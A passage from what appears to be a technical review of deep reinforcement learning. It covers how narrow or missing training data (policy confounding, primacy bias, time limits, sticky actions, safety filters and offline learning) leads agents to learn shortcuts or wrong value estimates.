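A policy can also make a useless variable look useful. In another example from Suau and colleagues, an agent sees its location and a clock while it crosses a grid to a goal. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, its location can be inferred from the time, so the network could choose actions by the clock and ignore the location. One wasted move would then mistime every later action. Suau and colleagues connect this to earlier observations in larger environments. Machado and colleagues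 noted in 2018 that agents could score well in deterministic Atari games by memorizing sequences of actions, and Song and colleagues found in 2020 that agents used game timers and background clouds as cues.

### PPO, DQN and the size of the buffer

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DQN (deep Q-network). PPO is on-policy, and in these experiments each round of updates used only the latest 128 steps. DQN is off-policy and sampled from a buffer of 100,000 transitions. They periodically tested the agents in the original environments and in altered versions, and averaged the results over 10 training runs with different random seeds.

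The other two environments work as follows:

- *Key2Door* is a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the far end. The agent can't see whether it has the key, so it must remember where it has been. In training it always starts near the key and has always collected it by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell, without the key.
- *Diversion* requires no memory. The agent sees its column and its row, and the best route stays in the top row, so the network can learn to ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

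In all three, PPO's returns at first rose in both the training and the test version, but its return in the test version fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions long after its policy had settled.

PPO and DQN differ in many ways besides the age of their data, so this comparison alone doesn't show that old data caused the difference in performance. A second experiment is cleaner because it changed only the buffer size. When the buffer held the latest 10,000 transitions instead of 100,000, DQN's performance on the ice also declined. Buffer size affected the results in Key2Door and Diversion too.

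The timing fits this explanation. DQN stopped making random moves after 20,000 steps, so from step 30,000 on, the small buffer held only data collected without them. A buffer of 100,000 would keep some of the early random episodes until step 120,000. In a long training run, a large buffer may therefore only postpone the problem unless the agent keeps exploring.

Continued exploration helped in some cases. In the T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer still coped with the ice if it kept choosing 10% of its moves at random. PPO has no setting that fixes the share of random moves, so the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. With this noise, PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined after it learned the best policy. Adding randomness also improved the results in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

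Adding more noise is not always an option, because an agent in a dangerous setting may have to stay within certain limits. Strong noise can also change which policy is best. Next to a cliff, for example, an agent that sometimes moves at random does better if it stays away from the edge.

Suau and colleagues describe the three gridworlds as "pedagogical examples" and designed them to contain a shortcut that the test would expose. The results show that standard algorithms can lose a correct behavior through policy confounding, but Suau and colleagues leave open how much this occurs in more realistic settings.

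### Weighting samples by advantage

PPO's failure may have had a more specific cause than its on-policy data. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) returned to the same three environments and examined how training weights each sample.

PPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE are *policy gradient* methods. They change the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a weight, which can be the value Q(s, a) or the advantage, Q(s, a) minus the value of the state. Both weights give the same update on average, but they give different updates when a batch of data is small and omits the rare cases.

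Suppose the network's representation Φ lumps several states together. The value it subtracts is then an average over all of them, and Suau proved that the advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state-action pair among all the pairs that the representation lumps together, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. As a pair becomes more common, the factor in front gets closer to zero.

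Suau worked this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The table gives the figures for the cell before the door, with a network that uses only location. Moving right from that cell with the key opens the door and has a Q-value of 1, compared with 0 without the key.

| Probability of the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
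|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the top row, for example, moving right with the key makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of all pairs, so the factor in front is 1 − 0.416 = 0.584. The other pairs are worth 0.477 on average, and 0.584 × (1 − 0.477) is about 0.305.

If training weights updates by raw Q-values, every successful move to the right gets full weight and makes moving right more likely, while every failed one gets zero weight and changes nothing. If it uses advantages instead, then once the agent almost always has the key, another success hardly changes the policy, while a rare failure pushes the policy strongly away from moving right without the key.

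The difference matters because batches are small. In the middle row, the agent lacks the key in 1.8% of visits. Even if all 32 samples in a batch came from this cell, more than half of batches (0.982³² ≈ 56%) would contain no visit without the key. Each of those batches would strengthen the habit of moving right at this location, about 25 times more weakly with advantages than with Q-values.

The experimental results were consistent with this. Over 10 seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three environments, while PPO agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. Results with REINFORCE were similar. Larger batches also helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

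Standard PPO failed in the earlier experiments even though it already uses advantages. Suau hypothesizes that this happened because most implementations normalize the advantages within each batch before updating the network. If a batch contains only small advantages, dividing them by their small spread makes them large again, which removes the protection. The Key2Door results support this hypothesis, since agents performed poorly with normalization and well without it.

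The improvement may have a second cause. In the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal, but those trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes. This kept q in the earlier calculation below 1, so remembering the signal still helped. This effect and the weighting of rare samples both follow from the same change to the algorithm, and the experiments don't separate them.

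Random actions may not have helped in Key2Door because the agent still almost always had the key when it reached the cell before the door. With two possible moves, an agent that has 20% of its actions replaced with random ones still takes the best action about 90% of the time, and it has the key in 99.9% of its visits to that cell. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key in 83.2% of its visits, because it always starts near the key. A different starting position would break the correlation between being in that cell and having the key much more directly than random actions do.

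Suau cautions that using the advantage as a remedy does not guarantee a truly causal representation. The formula requires estimates of Q that come at least partly from actual rewards, not entirely from a network that ignores the same variables. The tests used the three environments built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones.

### When a shortcut blocks further learning

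In the T-Maze, the shortcut does no harm until the ice appears. But a poor representation can also keep an agent from finding a better policy in its training environment. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) calls this a *confounding policy update*.

In their example, the agent reaches one of two states, the second with a small probability ε. It nearly always takes an action that is worth the same in both, so the network can give both states the same representation. Another action earns 2 in the common state but loses 2/ε in the rare one, which is 20 when ε = 0.1. If the agent discovers the gain of 2 and switches to that action while its network still merges the two states, it earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average. To avoid this, it would have to learn to tell the states apart before switching, but its data from the old policy give it almost no reason to.

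Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with two corridors that look different but give the agent the same rewards if it keeps moving right. Moving up at the end of one corridor earns a large bonus, but at the end of the other it brings a much larger penalty. PPO's network merged its representations of the two final cells, and the agent always moved right, for a return of about 4.8. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, also trains the network to predict rewards and next states, and limits how much these extra goals can change the policy in one update. DeepSPI distinguished the two cells and reached a return of about 8.

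They then ran DeepSPI on 57 Atari games with added randomness, where it scored higher than PPO overall. Those scores can't show whether fewer false correlations were the reason. The small maze is better evidence on that point because there they measured the distance between the two representations directly.

### Too much training on early data

Earlier research found that some agents stopped improving because of what happened at the start of training. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defined *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

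Their most extreme experiment used a simulated four-legged robot and SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm that normally updates its networks once per step. They collected 100 transitions, updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the agent had still not recovered.

Bad data could not fully explain such failures. In another experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a second agent with freshly initialized networks improved rapidly when given the first agent's replay buffer. The buffer contained enough information to learn the task, but the first agent's networks had been unable to use it.

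This suggested the simple remedy of resetting part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an algorithm for Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. The interquartile mean score, which averages the middle half of the runs, rose from 0.380 to 0.478 for SPR on 26 Atari games and from 501 to 656 for SAC on simulated control tasks. The gains were largest when the agent made many updates per step. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

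*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a simpler task and reached a different explanation. The agents collected 1,000 samples and made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates before continuing. Their value estimates became extreme even for the states and actions in the data, where an agent that had merely overfitted its early data would have had accurate values. The agents could still learn afterwards, though it often took a long time.

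They traced the growth in estimated values to actions missing from the data. When SAC updates its estimate for one step, it uses the estimated value of the action its policy would take next, which may not appear in the buffer. An estimate that is too high can then raise other estimates, and the optimizer's momentum amplifies the change. To test this, they added a penalty that kept the policy close to the recorded actions during the early updates. The values then grew much less, although the problem did not disappear.

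Hussing and colleagues got better results by rescaling the value network's internal features to a fixed length before the final layer, which stopped the runaway growth in the early-training experiment. On 15 control tasks, this network with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as a standard network with resets and 32 updates per step. On a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, an agent with resets did no better than random, while the new network learned well with a single update per step. Adding resets to the new network still helped somewhat, so runaway values were probably a major cause but not the only one.

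They also saw value estimates diverge at arbitrary points in ordinary training, not only near the start. They suspect the coverage of states and actions matters more than the amount of experience. If so, part of what looked like too much attention to early data was due to wrong value estimates for actions missing from the data.

In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Klein, Luther and colleagues survey research on how networks lose the ability to learn from new data. They report that explanations have shifted from early overfitting to causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as inactive units and growing weights. They think a high number of updates per step makes this problem worse but is unlikely to be its main cause. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) notes that it remains unclear why resets work so well.

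Primacy bias and policy confounding need different tests. An agent with primacy bias scores badly in its training environment, even though its buffer may contain the data it needs to do better. An agent with policy confounding can score perfectly in training, and its recent data lack the cases that would expose the shortcut. Resetting its network would probably not help if the buffer is narrow, because the new network would train on data with the same false correlation.

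Suau and colleagues hypothesize that the two problems may still be related, because an early random policy could also create false correlations that are hard to unlearn. But experiments by Hussing and colleagues point to another mechanism for much of the effect.

The proposed remedies also conflict over what to do with old data. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, point out that an agent that samples evenly from a growing buffer uses the oldest transitions far more often in total than newer ones. It can be expected to use a transition added at step t roughly β·ln(N/t) times, where N is the number of training steps and β is the number of samples drawn per step. With their β of 2,560 and a million steps, it would use a transition from step 10,000 about 11,800 times and one from step 900,000 about 270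 times.

Resetting the network does not correct this imbalance. Kang and colleagues therefore made older transitions less likely to be drawn and added new layers to the value network during training. Together with resets, these changes raised SAC's final score by 53% on a walking task and 27% on a running task, compared with resets alone. In this experiment, a transition's sampling weight fell to a tenth of its original value after about 23,000 steps and then stayed there, because letting old data fade out entirely amounts to using a smaller buffer and can reduce performance.

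For an agent in the T-Maze, those old transitions may be the only ones that still show why the signal matters. Kang and colleagues measured performance on the tasks the agents had trained on, so their results don't show whether a tenth of the weight would preserve such a memory.

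## Experiments on limits the environment imposes without stating them

The agents in the T-Maze narrowed their own data by settling on one route. Designers also narrow an agent's data, often through a setting left out of the task description. The table lists six common limits.

| Limit | Example | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | A robot arm only ever has to reach points in one box | Movements to the rest of its range |
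| Fixed start | The agent in Key2Door always starts near the key | Nearly all approaches to the door without the key |
| Time limit | Episodes in the twelve-cell world stop after three moves from cell 1 | Everything beyond cell 4 |
| Early termination | A hopping robot's episode stops when its body drops too low | Getting up after a fall |
| Deterministic dynamics | A video game always responds to the same actions in the same way | Small slips in timing and their consequences |
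| Blocked actions | A filter corrects a robot's commands before it gets too close to an obstacle | Near-collisions and the ways out of them |

### A robot arm with convenient targets

In 2019, Lewis and colleagues studied restricted goals with a simulated UR5, a commercial robot arm. They used DDPG, then a standard off-policy algorithm. The agent had 100 steps to bring the tip of the arm within 10 cm of a target. They ran each condition five times. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes, with a test on 100 targets after every 100 episodes.

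| Where the targets came from | Success rate late in training (3 or 6 joints) |
|---|---|
| A box half a meter from the base | nearly 100% |
| The arm's whole range | about 40% |
| Anywhere below a height of 0.4 m | about 20% |
| A box around the base | about 20% |

The far box most resembles the usual versions of this task, and there nine of ten runs came close to 100% within 1,000 episodes. Its small size doesn't explain this. It had less than half the volume of the box around the base, but success stayed about as high when they raised its ceiling to 1 m, which made it slightly the larger of the two. (The comparison with the whole range is less clean, because the arm started from a different pose there.)

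Lewis and colleagues also tested two finished agents, trained with identical settings on the whole range, on 10,000 random targets. Each agent hit nearly every target in some regions and did badly in others, a pattern that an overall success rate of 40% would not show. The good regions differed between the two agents. They suspect that chance differences early in training had a large effect on where each agent became competent.

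The main experiment showed that a benchmark can hide how hard a task is. But each agent's test targets came from the same region as its training targets, so the results don't show how an agent trained on the far box would handle a target elsewhere. Testing that requires training an agent under a limit and then removing the limit.

### Time limits and early termination

Time limits are easy to remove after training. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained PPO agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 300 steps, then tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. Standard PPO did much worse than a version with one correction.

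The problem was how the agent learned from the last step of each episode. Missing states were probably not the main cause, since a robot hopping at step 5,000 is in much the same position as one hopping at step 50. Many algorithms fit each value estimate to the reward for one step plus the estimated value of the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. If the robot falls and the episode is really over, there is no later value to add. Standard implementations also added nothing when time ran out, as if the robot could never have earned more reward.

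Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The correct value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But at the last step before the time limit, the robot learns from a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If it can't tell how much time is left, it averages the wrong targets with the right ones. With a limit of 300 steps, its estimate settles at about 75.

The correction, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, still adds the value of the next state when an episode ends only because it reached the time limit. With it, an agent trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

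When a task actually ends at its time limit, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues gave PPO the remaining time in a 300-step version of Hopper, and the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Bootstrapping can even teach an agent routes longer than any it has taken. In one gridworld experiment, episodes lasted three moves and started in random cells, with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. With standard Q-learning, the agent learned to head for the nearer goal. With the correction, it learned to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere, because each cell's value drew on its neighbors' values, so information about the goal spread from episode to episode.

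This works only if the episodes together cover the environment. If every episode in the twelve-cell world started in cell 1 and stopped after three moves, the agent would never learn about the goal in cell 7, even with the correction. Pardo and colleagues recommend random starting states for this reason.

Their work also bears on the dispute about old data. Zhang and Sutton had reported in 2017 that large replay buffers could badly harm learning, with a 200-step gridworld as one of their examples. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect over 30 seeds, then added the correction, and buffer size made almost no difference. How often an agent runs out of time in a given state depends on its policy. Without the correction, the stored data therefore reflect time-outs that the current policy might no longer cause. Some of the harm blamed on old experience came from treating time-outs as real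 endings. (Gymnasium, the successor to the software toolkit they used, now reports the two kinds of ending separately.)

Such corrections cannot help when an episode ends at a failure and the missing states come after it. Hopper episodes end when the body drops below 0.7 m, so the data contain falls but no examples of getting up.

Ending episodes at failures can also leave an agent with too little data to learn the task. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that PPO did not learn to fly a simulated drone if they ended each episode when the drone first broke its limits on position, speed and angle. When they let episodes continue, the drone broke a limit in about 83% of training steps, so episodes that ended at the first breach would probably have been very short.

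### Games that always respond in the same way

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing agents, originally had no randomness. Nearly every game started in the same state each time, and the same actions always produced the same result, so an agent could score well by repeating a memorized sequence of actions.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the histories it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. They compared it with DQN before and after adding *sticky actions*, which give the game a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

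The average delay is only a third of a time step, so an agent that responds to the screen can usually adjust. An agent replaying a stored sequence can't, and if the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training on 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
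|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five games when they had no randomness, and in none when they had sticky actions. Each score comes from an agent that trained and played in the same version of the game, so the table doesn't show whether DQN learned to cope with sticky actions by training in the original games.

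Hausknecht and Stone ran that kind of test in 2015, and Machado and colleagues reprint the results. They trained one agent in deterministic games and another with random disturbances. The first did better without disturbances, but across 61 games it did significantly worse than the second under several kinds of mild randomness. Both agents came from a method that evolves neural networks, so the result doesn't apply directly to DQN.

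Varying only the start of the game would not have exposed the Brute's reliance on predictability. Some researchers began each test with a random number of idle steps, or from a position in a human's game, but the rest of the game was as predictable as before. In Freeway, the idle steps changed nothing. Replacing some actions with random ones makes the whole game unpredictable, but a single random move in Q\*bert can throw the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful agent can avoid this by stopping before it reaches the edge.

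Other researchers soon adopted sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018) presents a software framework for reinforcement learning research that turns them on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the 25% setting in all its experiments.

Machado and colleagues also recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. Some researchers had ended training episodes whenever the player lost a life. This can teach an agent to avoid dying, but earlier work had found that it can also hurt performance.

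### Training behind a safety filter

A *safety filter* checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would lead to danger. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in a gridworld with lava, where agents whose risky moves were unavailable earned high rewards early on and rarely broke the safety rule. An agent without this protection also reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

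The protected agent gets little or no experience of danger, and it can also come to depend on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this by testing their simulated drone with and without its filter. The drone had to follow a figure eight, but its position limits were 5% tighter than the figure eight, so perfect tracking would have violated them. Training with the filter also added a penalty, with weight α, for the size of each correction. The highest possible score is 250, and each reported number is an average over five training runs and 100 starting states.

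| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, agents did well behind the filter and collapsed without it. With a large one, they scored about the same either way. (The score measures only how well the drone follows the figure. Without the filter, every group broke the limits.)

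A lack of dangerous states in training can't fully explain the collapse. The filtered agents all broke the limits in only about 0.2% of training steps, so those with α = 10 had hardly more experience of danger than those with α = 0.1. But the large penalty gave the α = 10 agents an incentive to propose safe actions themselves.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe a likely mechanism, which they call *action aliasing*. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed near a wall at 1 meter per second. Proposals of 1, 2 and 5 meters per second all have the same effect and earn the same reward, so an agent that learns a value for each proposal has no reason to prefer 1 to 5. If the filter is removed, the agent may drive into the wall at full speed.

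A more recent experiment goes further in separating wrong values from missing states. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. They used a filter to prevent all collisions during training and removed it for the test. SAC, which can overvalue unsafe proposals as just described, had collisions in 98.3% of episodes. IQL (implicit Q-learning), which learned only from the safe actions the robots carried out, had collisions in 8.0%. With both methods, nearly all the robots reached their goals.

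Most of SAC's collisions therefore seem to come from wrong values for unsafe actions, though the split is rough because the two algorithms also differ in other ways. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the lack of near-collision states in the buffer.

To fill that gap, they made up states in which robots were close to obstacles or to each other, computed the filter's action for each, and trained the policy to imitate it. This resembles DAgger, except that no robot has to enter the states. With this addition, neither algorithm had any collisions in the three-robot test.

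They also tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles. Without the extra training, both algorithms had collisions in every episode. With it, IQL had collisions in 7% of episodes and SAC in 13%. The filter is only partly responsible for the gap in the training data here, because three robots can't produce a crowd of sixteen even without the filter.

They proved that small errors need not build up over a run, unlike in the T² bound for behavior cloning. Their filter keeps a margin around each obstacle and limits the robot's speed toward the margin to k times the remaining distance. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds this limit by more than ν, the robot can enter the margin by at most ν/k, however long the run. With ν = 0.1 meters per second and k = 2 per second, that is 5 cm.

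This guarantee applies to robots that set their speed directly, and it requires the error to stay small in the states the robot visits. The bound on the probability of a collision therefore contains a ratio like the concentrability coefficient, with the invented states in place of the data. Designers can choose those states, which they can't do with a fixed data set, but they still have to guess where the robot will go. In the setting with three robots and four obstacles, policies that observed the whole arena had collisions in 7–8% of episodes even with the extra training, while policies that observed only each robot's surroundings had none.

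### When restrictions still allow the best policy

An agent that keeps its safety filter doesn't need to know how to act without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that such an agent can still learn the best safe policy if the filter is *perfect*. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

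This works because the best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns as much reward with the filter as without. Anything the agent does through the filter is safe, so the agent can't earn more than the best safe policy. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy.

The proof assumes that every episode starts in a safe state and that the environment and the filter don't change. Practical filters are approximations. Oh and colleagues tested two of them on a simulated car in two tasks, with five seeds each. One simulated the consequences of each proposed action and allowed no violations. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some, though fewer than training without a filter. With either filter, final rewards matched or exceeded those of standard SAC.

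*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid needless corrections.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, sets the harder goal of having the agent learn the best policy for the *unrestricted* problem while a supervisor restricts its exploration. The supervisor's decisions depend on how the agent reached a state, so it can block an action on one visit and permit it on the next. Chen calls the supervisor optimality-preserving if the agent still has some chance of trying every action in every non-goal state. This holds exactly when, for each of these states and actions, the supervisor permits some sequence of actions that leads to the state and continues with that action.

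In a four-by-four grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, a rule against moving right twice in a row passes the test. An agent that moves right from the start into the second cell of the top row can't immediately move right again, but it can if it reaches that cell by going down, right and up. A rule that allows moving right only immediately after moving down fails because no downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there.

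But the second rule still permits the route down, right, down, right, down, right, which is as short as any other. Chen's condition guarantees that the agent can learn the correct value of every action, which finding a good route from the start doesn't always require. The condition requires much more data than the result of Oh and colleagues does, and a filter that always blocks a dangerous action can never meet it. Checking the condition also requires an environment that is deterministic and fully known. Even when the condition holds, some permitted sequences may be so unlikely that the agent hardly ever tries them.

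### Learning about danger from separate data

An agent can also learn about accidents before it starts its task. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collected a separate data set of violations for this purpose. In navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various spots and steered it toward the nearest obstacle. In tasks where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, they added noise to the arm's movements near the block.

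They used these data to train two networks. A *safety critic* estimates the probability of a future violation, giving less weight to later ones, and a *recovery policy* chooses actions that reduce this estimate. A third network, the task policy, then learns the task. If the critic's estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. In six simulated tasks, it was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next best method, and in an experiment on a physical surgical robot it was 3 times as high. They supplied 20,000 recorded steps for one of the block tasks, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping the training on separate data made results much worse, while not updating the critic and the recovery policy during the task hurt them much less. Somebody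 has to cause the recorded violations, but this can happen under human supervision.

When a recovery policy replaces an action, *Recovery RL* trains the task policy on the action it proposed. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their agents rarely succeeded when trained on the executed action. Gadipudi and colleagues instead use the executed action, because values learned for proposed actions hide how dangerous those actions are. Both choices make sense, because a policy that keeps its protection after training has to learn what happens when the recovery policy replaces its proposed actions, while a policy that will lose its protection has to learn what the actions themselves do.

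An agent can also learn about danger from its own past experience. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy only on recent experience, but trains the safety networks on both recent experience and a buffer of earlier unsafe and near-boundary steps. The buffer helps keep the safety networks from forgetting these situations as the task policy changes.

In most of the tasks in *Recovery RL*, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic's estimate had correctly passed the threshold, but the recovery policy failed to bring the agent back. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor where a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

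## Experiments with data the agent cannot add to

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents kept collecting data while they learned. When such an agent overrates an action, it tends to try that action, and the worse-than-expected result lowers its estimate. An offline agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot correct its estimate by trying the action, so offline learning is a good way to study gaps in the data.

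Learning from fixed data also has practical uses. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a company that can't put an unsafe driving program on the road to collect better data, so it has to train the program on records of human driving. If those records omit what the best policy does, the concentrability coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee of improvement without further assumptions.

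### How one overrated action spreads

Q-learning fits its estimate for each recorded step to the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there, including actions that the data do not contain. If the network overrates one of those, the maximum picks it, and the error enters the target.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a chain of recorded steps leads to a state Z. Every reward is 0, so every correct value is 0.

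1. In Z, the only recorded action ends the episode, and the network correctly values it at 0. But the network values another action, which nobody has taken in Z, at 10.
2. The target for the recorded step into Z is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so training raises the value of that step from 0 to 9.
3. The target for the step before that is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
4. Ten steps before Z, the error is still 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5.

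The network may fit all these targets perfectly. Its training error is then zero, although the values of the recorded steps are wrong.

The error can also compound, because the same weights produce all the values. Suppose every point added to the value of the recorded step into Z also adds 1.2 points to the value of the unseen action. Each round of updates then raises the values by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much as the round before, so they grow without limit.

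Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, because taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. If the value estimates for ten unseen actions are each independently as likely to be 1 point too high as 1 point too low, at least one is too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem *extrapolation error*. It arises when a target uses an action that is rare or absent in the data for the next state. Absent data are the most obvious cause, but the paper lists two others. In a random environment, a few samples can misrepresent where an action leads. Training also gives most weight to whatever is common in the data, which may not be what the new policy does.

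Even perfect values on the data don't guarantee a good policy. In an example from the same paper, action a earns 1 point in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The best policy takes a in state 1, which leads to state 2, and then takes action b, which earns nothing but leads back to state 1. The data contain only these two steps. An older method estimates an action's value from the recorded examples of that action. It has one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, it values a at 5.26 and b at 4.74. Both values are correct for the recorded steps, but because a's is higher, the agent also chooses a in state 2 instead of b.

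### Learning from another agent's records

DQN and DDPG are off-policy algorithms, but the data in their replay buffers normally came from recent versions of the same agent. Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happened without that connection. They trained DDPG agents to control Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, on three kinds of data:

- *Final buffer*: all 1 million steps that another DDPG agent had taken during training, with a lot of random noise in its actions.
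- *Concurrent*: the growing buffer of a second DDPG agent that learned at the same time. Both agents trained on the same buffer, but only one of them added to it.
- *Imitation*: 1 million steps from a fully trained agent.

The agents that collected no data performed much worse than those that did, and their value estimates were unstable or grew out of control. The gap was large in every run of the concurrent experiment. The new agent trained on the expert's data soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, because it overrated them and had no data showing how bad they were.

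DDPG did succeed offline on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, using only 5,000 steps of random behavior. Random actions can cover most of the situations that arise in tasks this small. On the larger tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues got good results with a new algorithm, BCQ, which considers only actions similar to those in the data. In every experiment, it matched or beat the average return of the recorded episodes. These results support their explanation, though BCQ also changed how the targets were computed.

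The problem also occurred outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared the offline algorithms of the time on several Atari games, using data from a single policy. These algorithms did worse than both DQN trained online and the policy that had collected the data. A version of BCQ for games did best among the offline methods.

### The tandem experiments

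The concurrent experiment left open why two agents with the same algorithm and the same data ended up so far apart. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took up this question in 2021. They compare their setup to a tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. (It also follows a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only that one developed adequate vision.)

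An active agent played Atari games and learned in the usual way with Double DQN, a variant of DQN. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order. It played only when its score was being measured. Training lasted 200 rounds of a million steps each.

Most of the experiments used Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with at least five runs each. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same effect across 57 Atari games and in several smaller environments. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, averaged over the 57 games. Their values tended to be similar for the action that the active agent ranked highest, and less so for the other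 actions, which are rare in the data.

To find the cause, they changed one part of the setup at a time:

| Change | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It used the active agent's networks to compute its targets | Still failed in all but the easiest games |
| The active agent made more random moves (up to 10%) | Came closer to the active agent's score |
| The game had sticky actions | Little difference |
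| It had a buffer of 2 or 4 million steps instead of 1 million | Fell behind more slowly |
| It made more updates on the same data | Did worse |
| It learned to copy the active network's values for all actions | Came much closer; no gap in some games |
| It shared the active network's first four layers and trained only the fifth | Did about as well as the active agent |
| 10–20% of its training data came from its own play | Came much closer |
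| 50% of its training data came from its own play | No gap |

The first change tested bootstrapping directly by having both agents learn from identical targets. The passive agent's values were no longer higher than the active agent's, but it still played poorly. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not the main cause. Pong was an exception, probably because it has few actions and most of them have no lasting consequences.

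Random moves add new choices to the data, while sticky actions don't change what the agent chooses. The difference between the two results suggests that the passive agent mainly lacked data on alternative actions.

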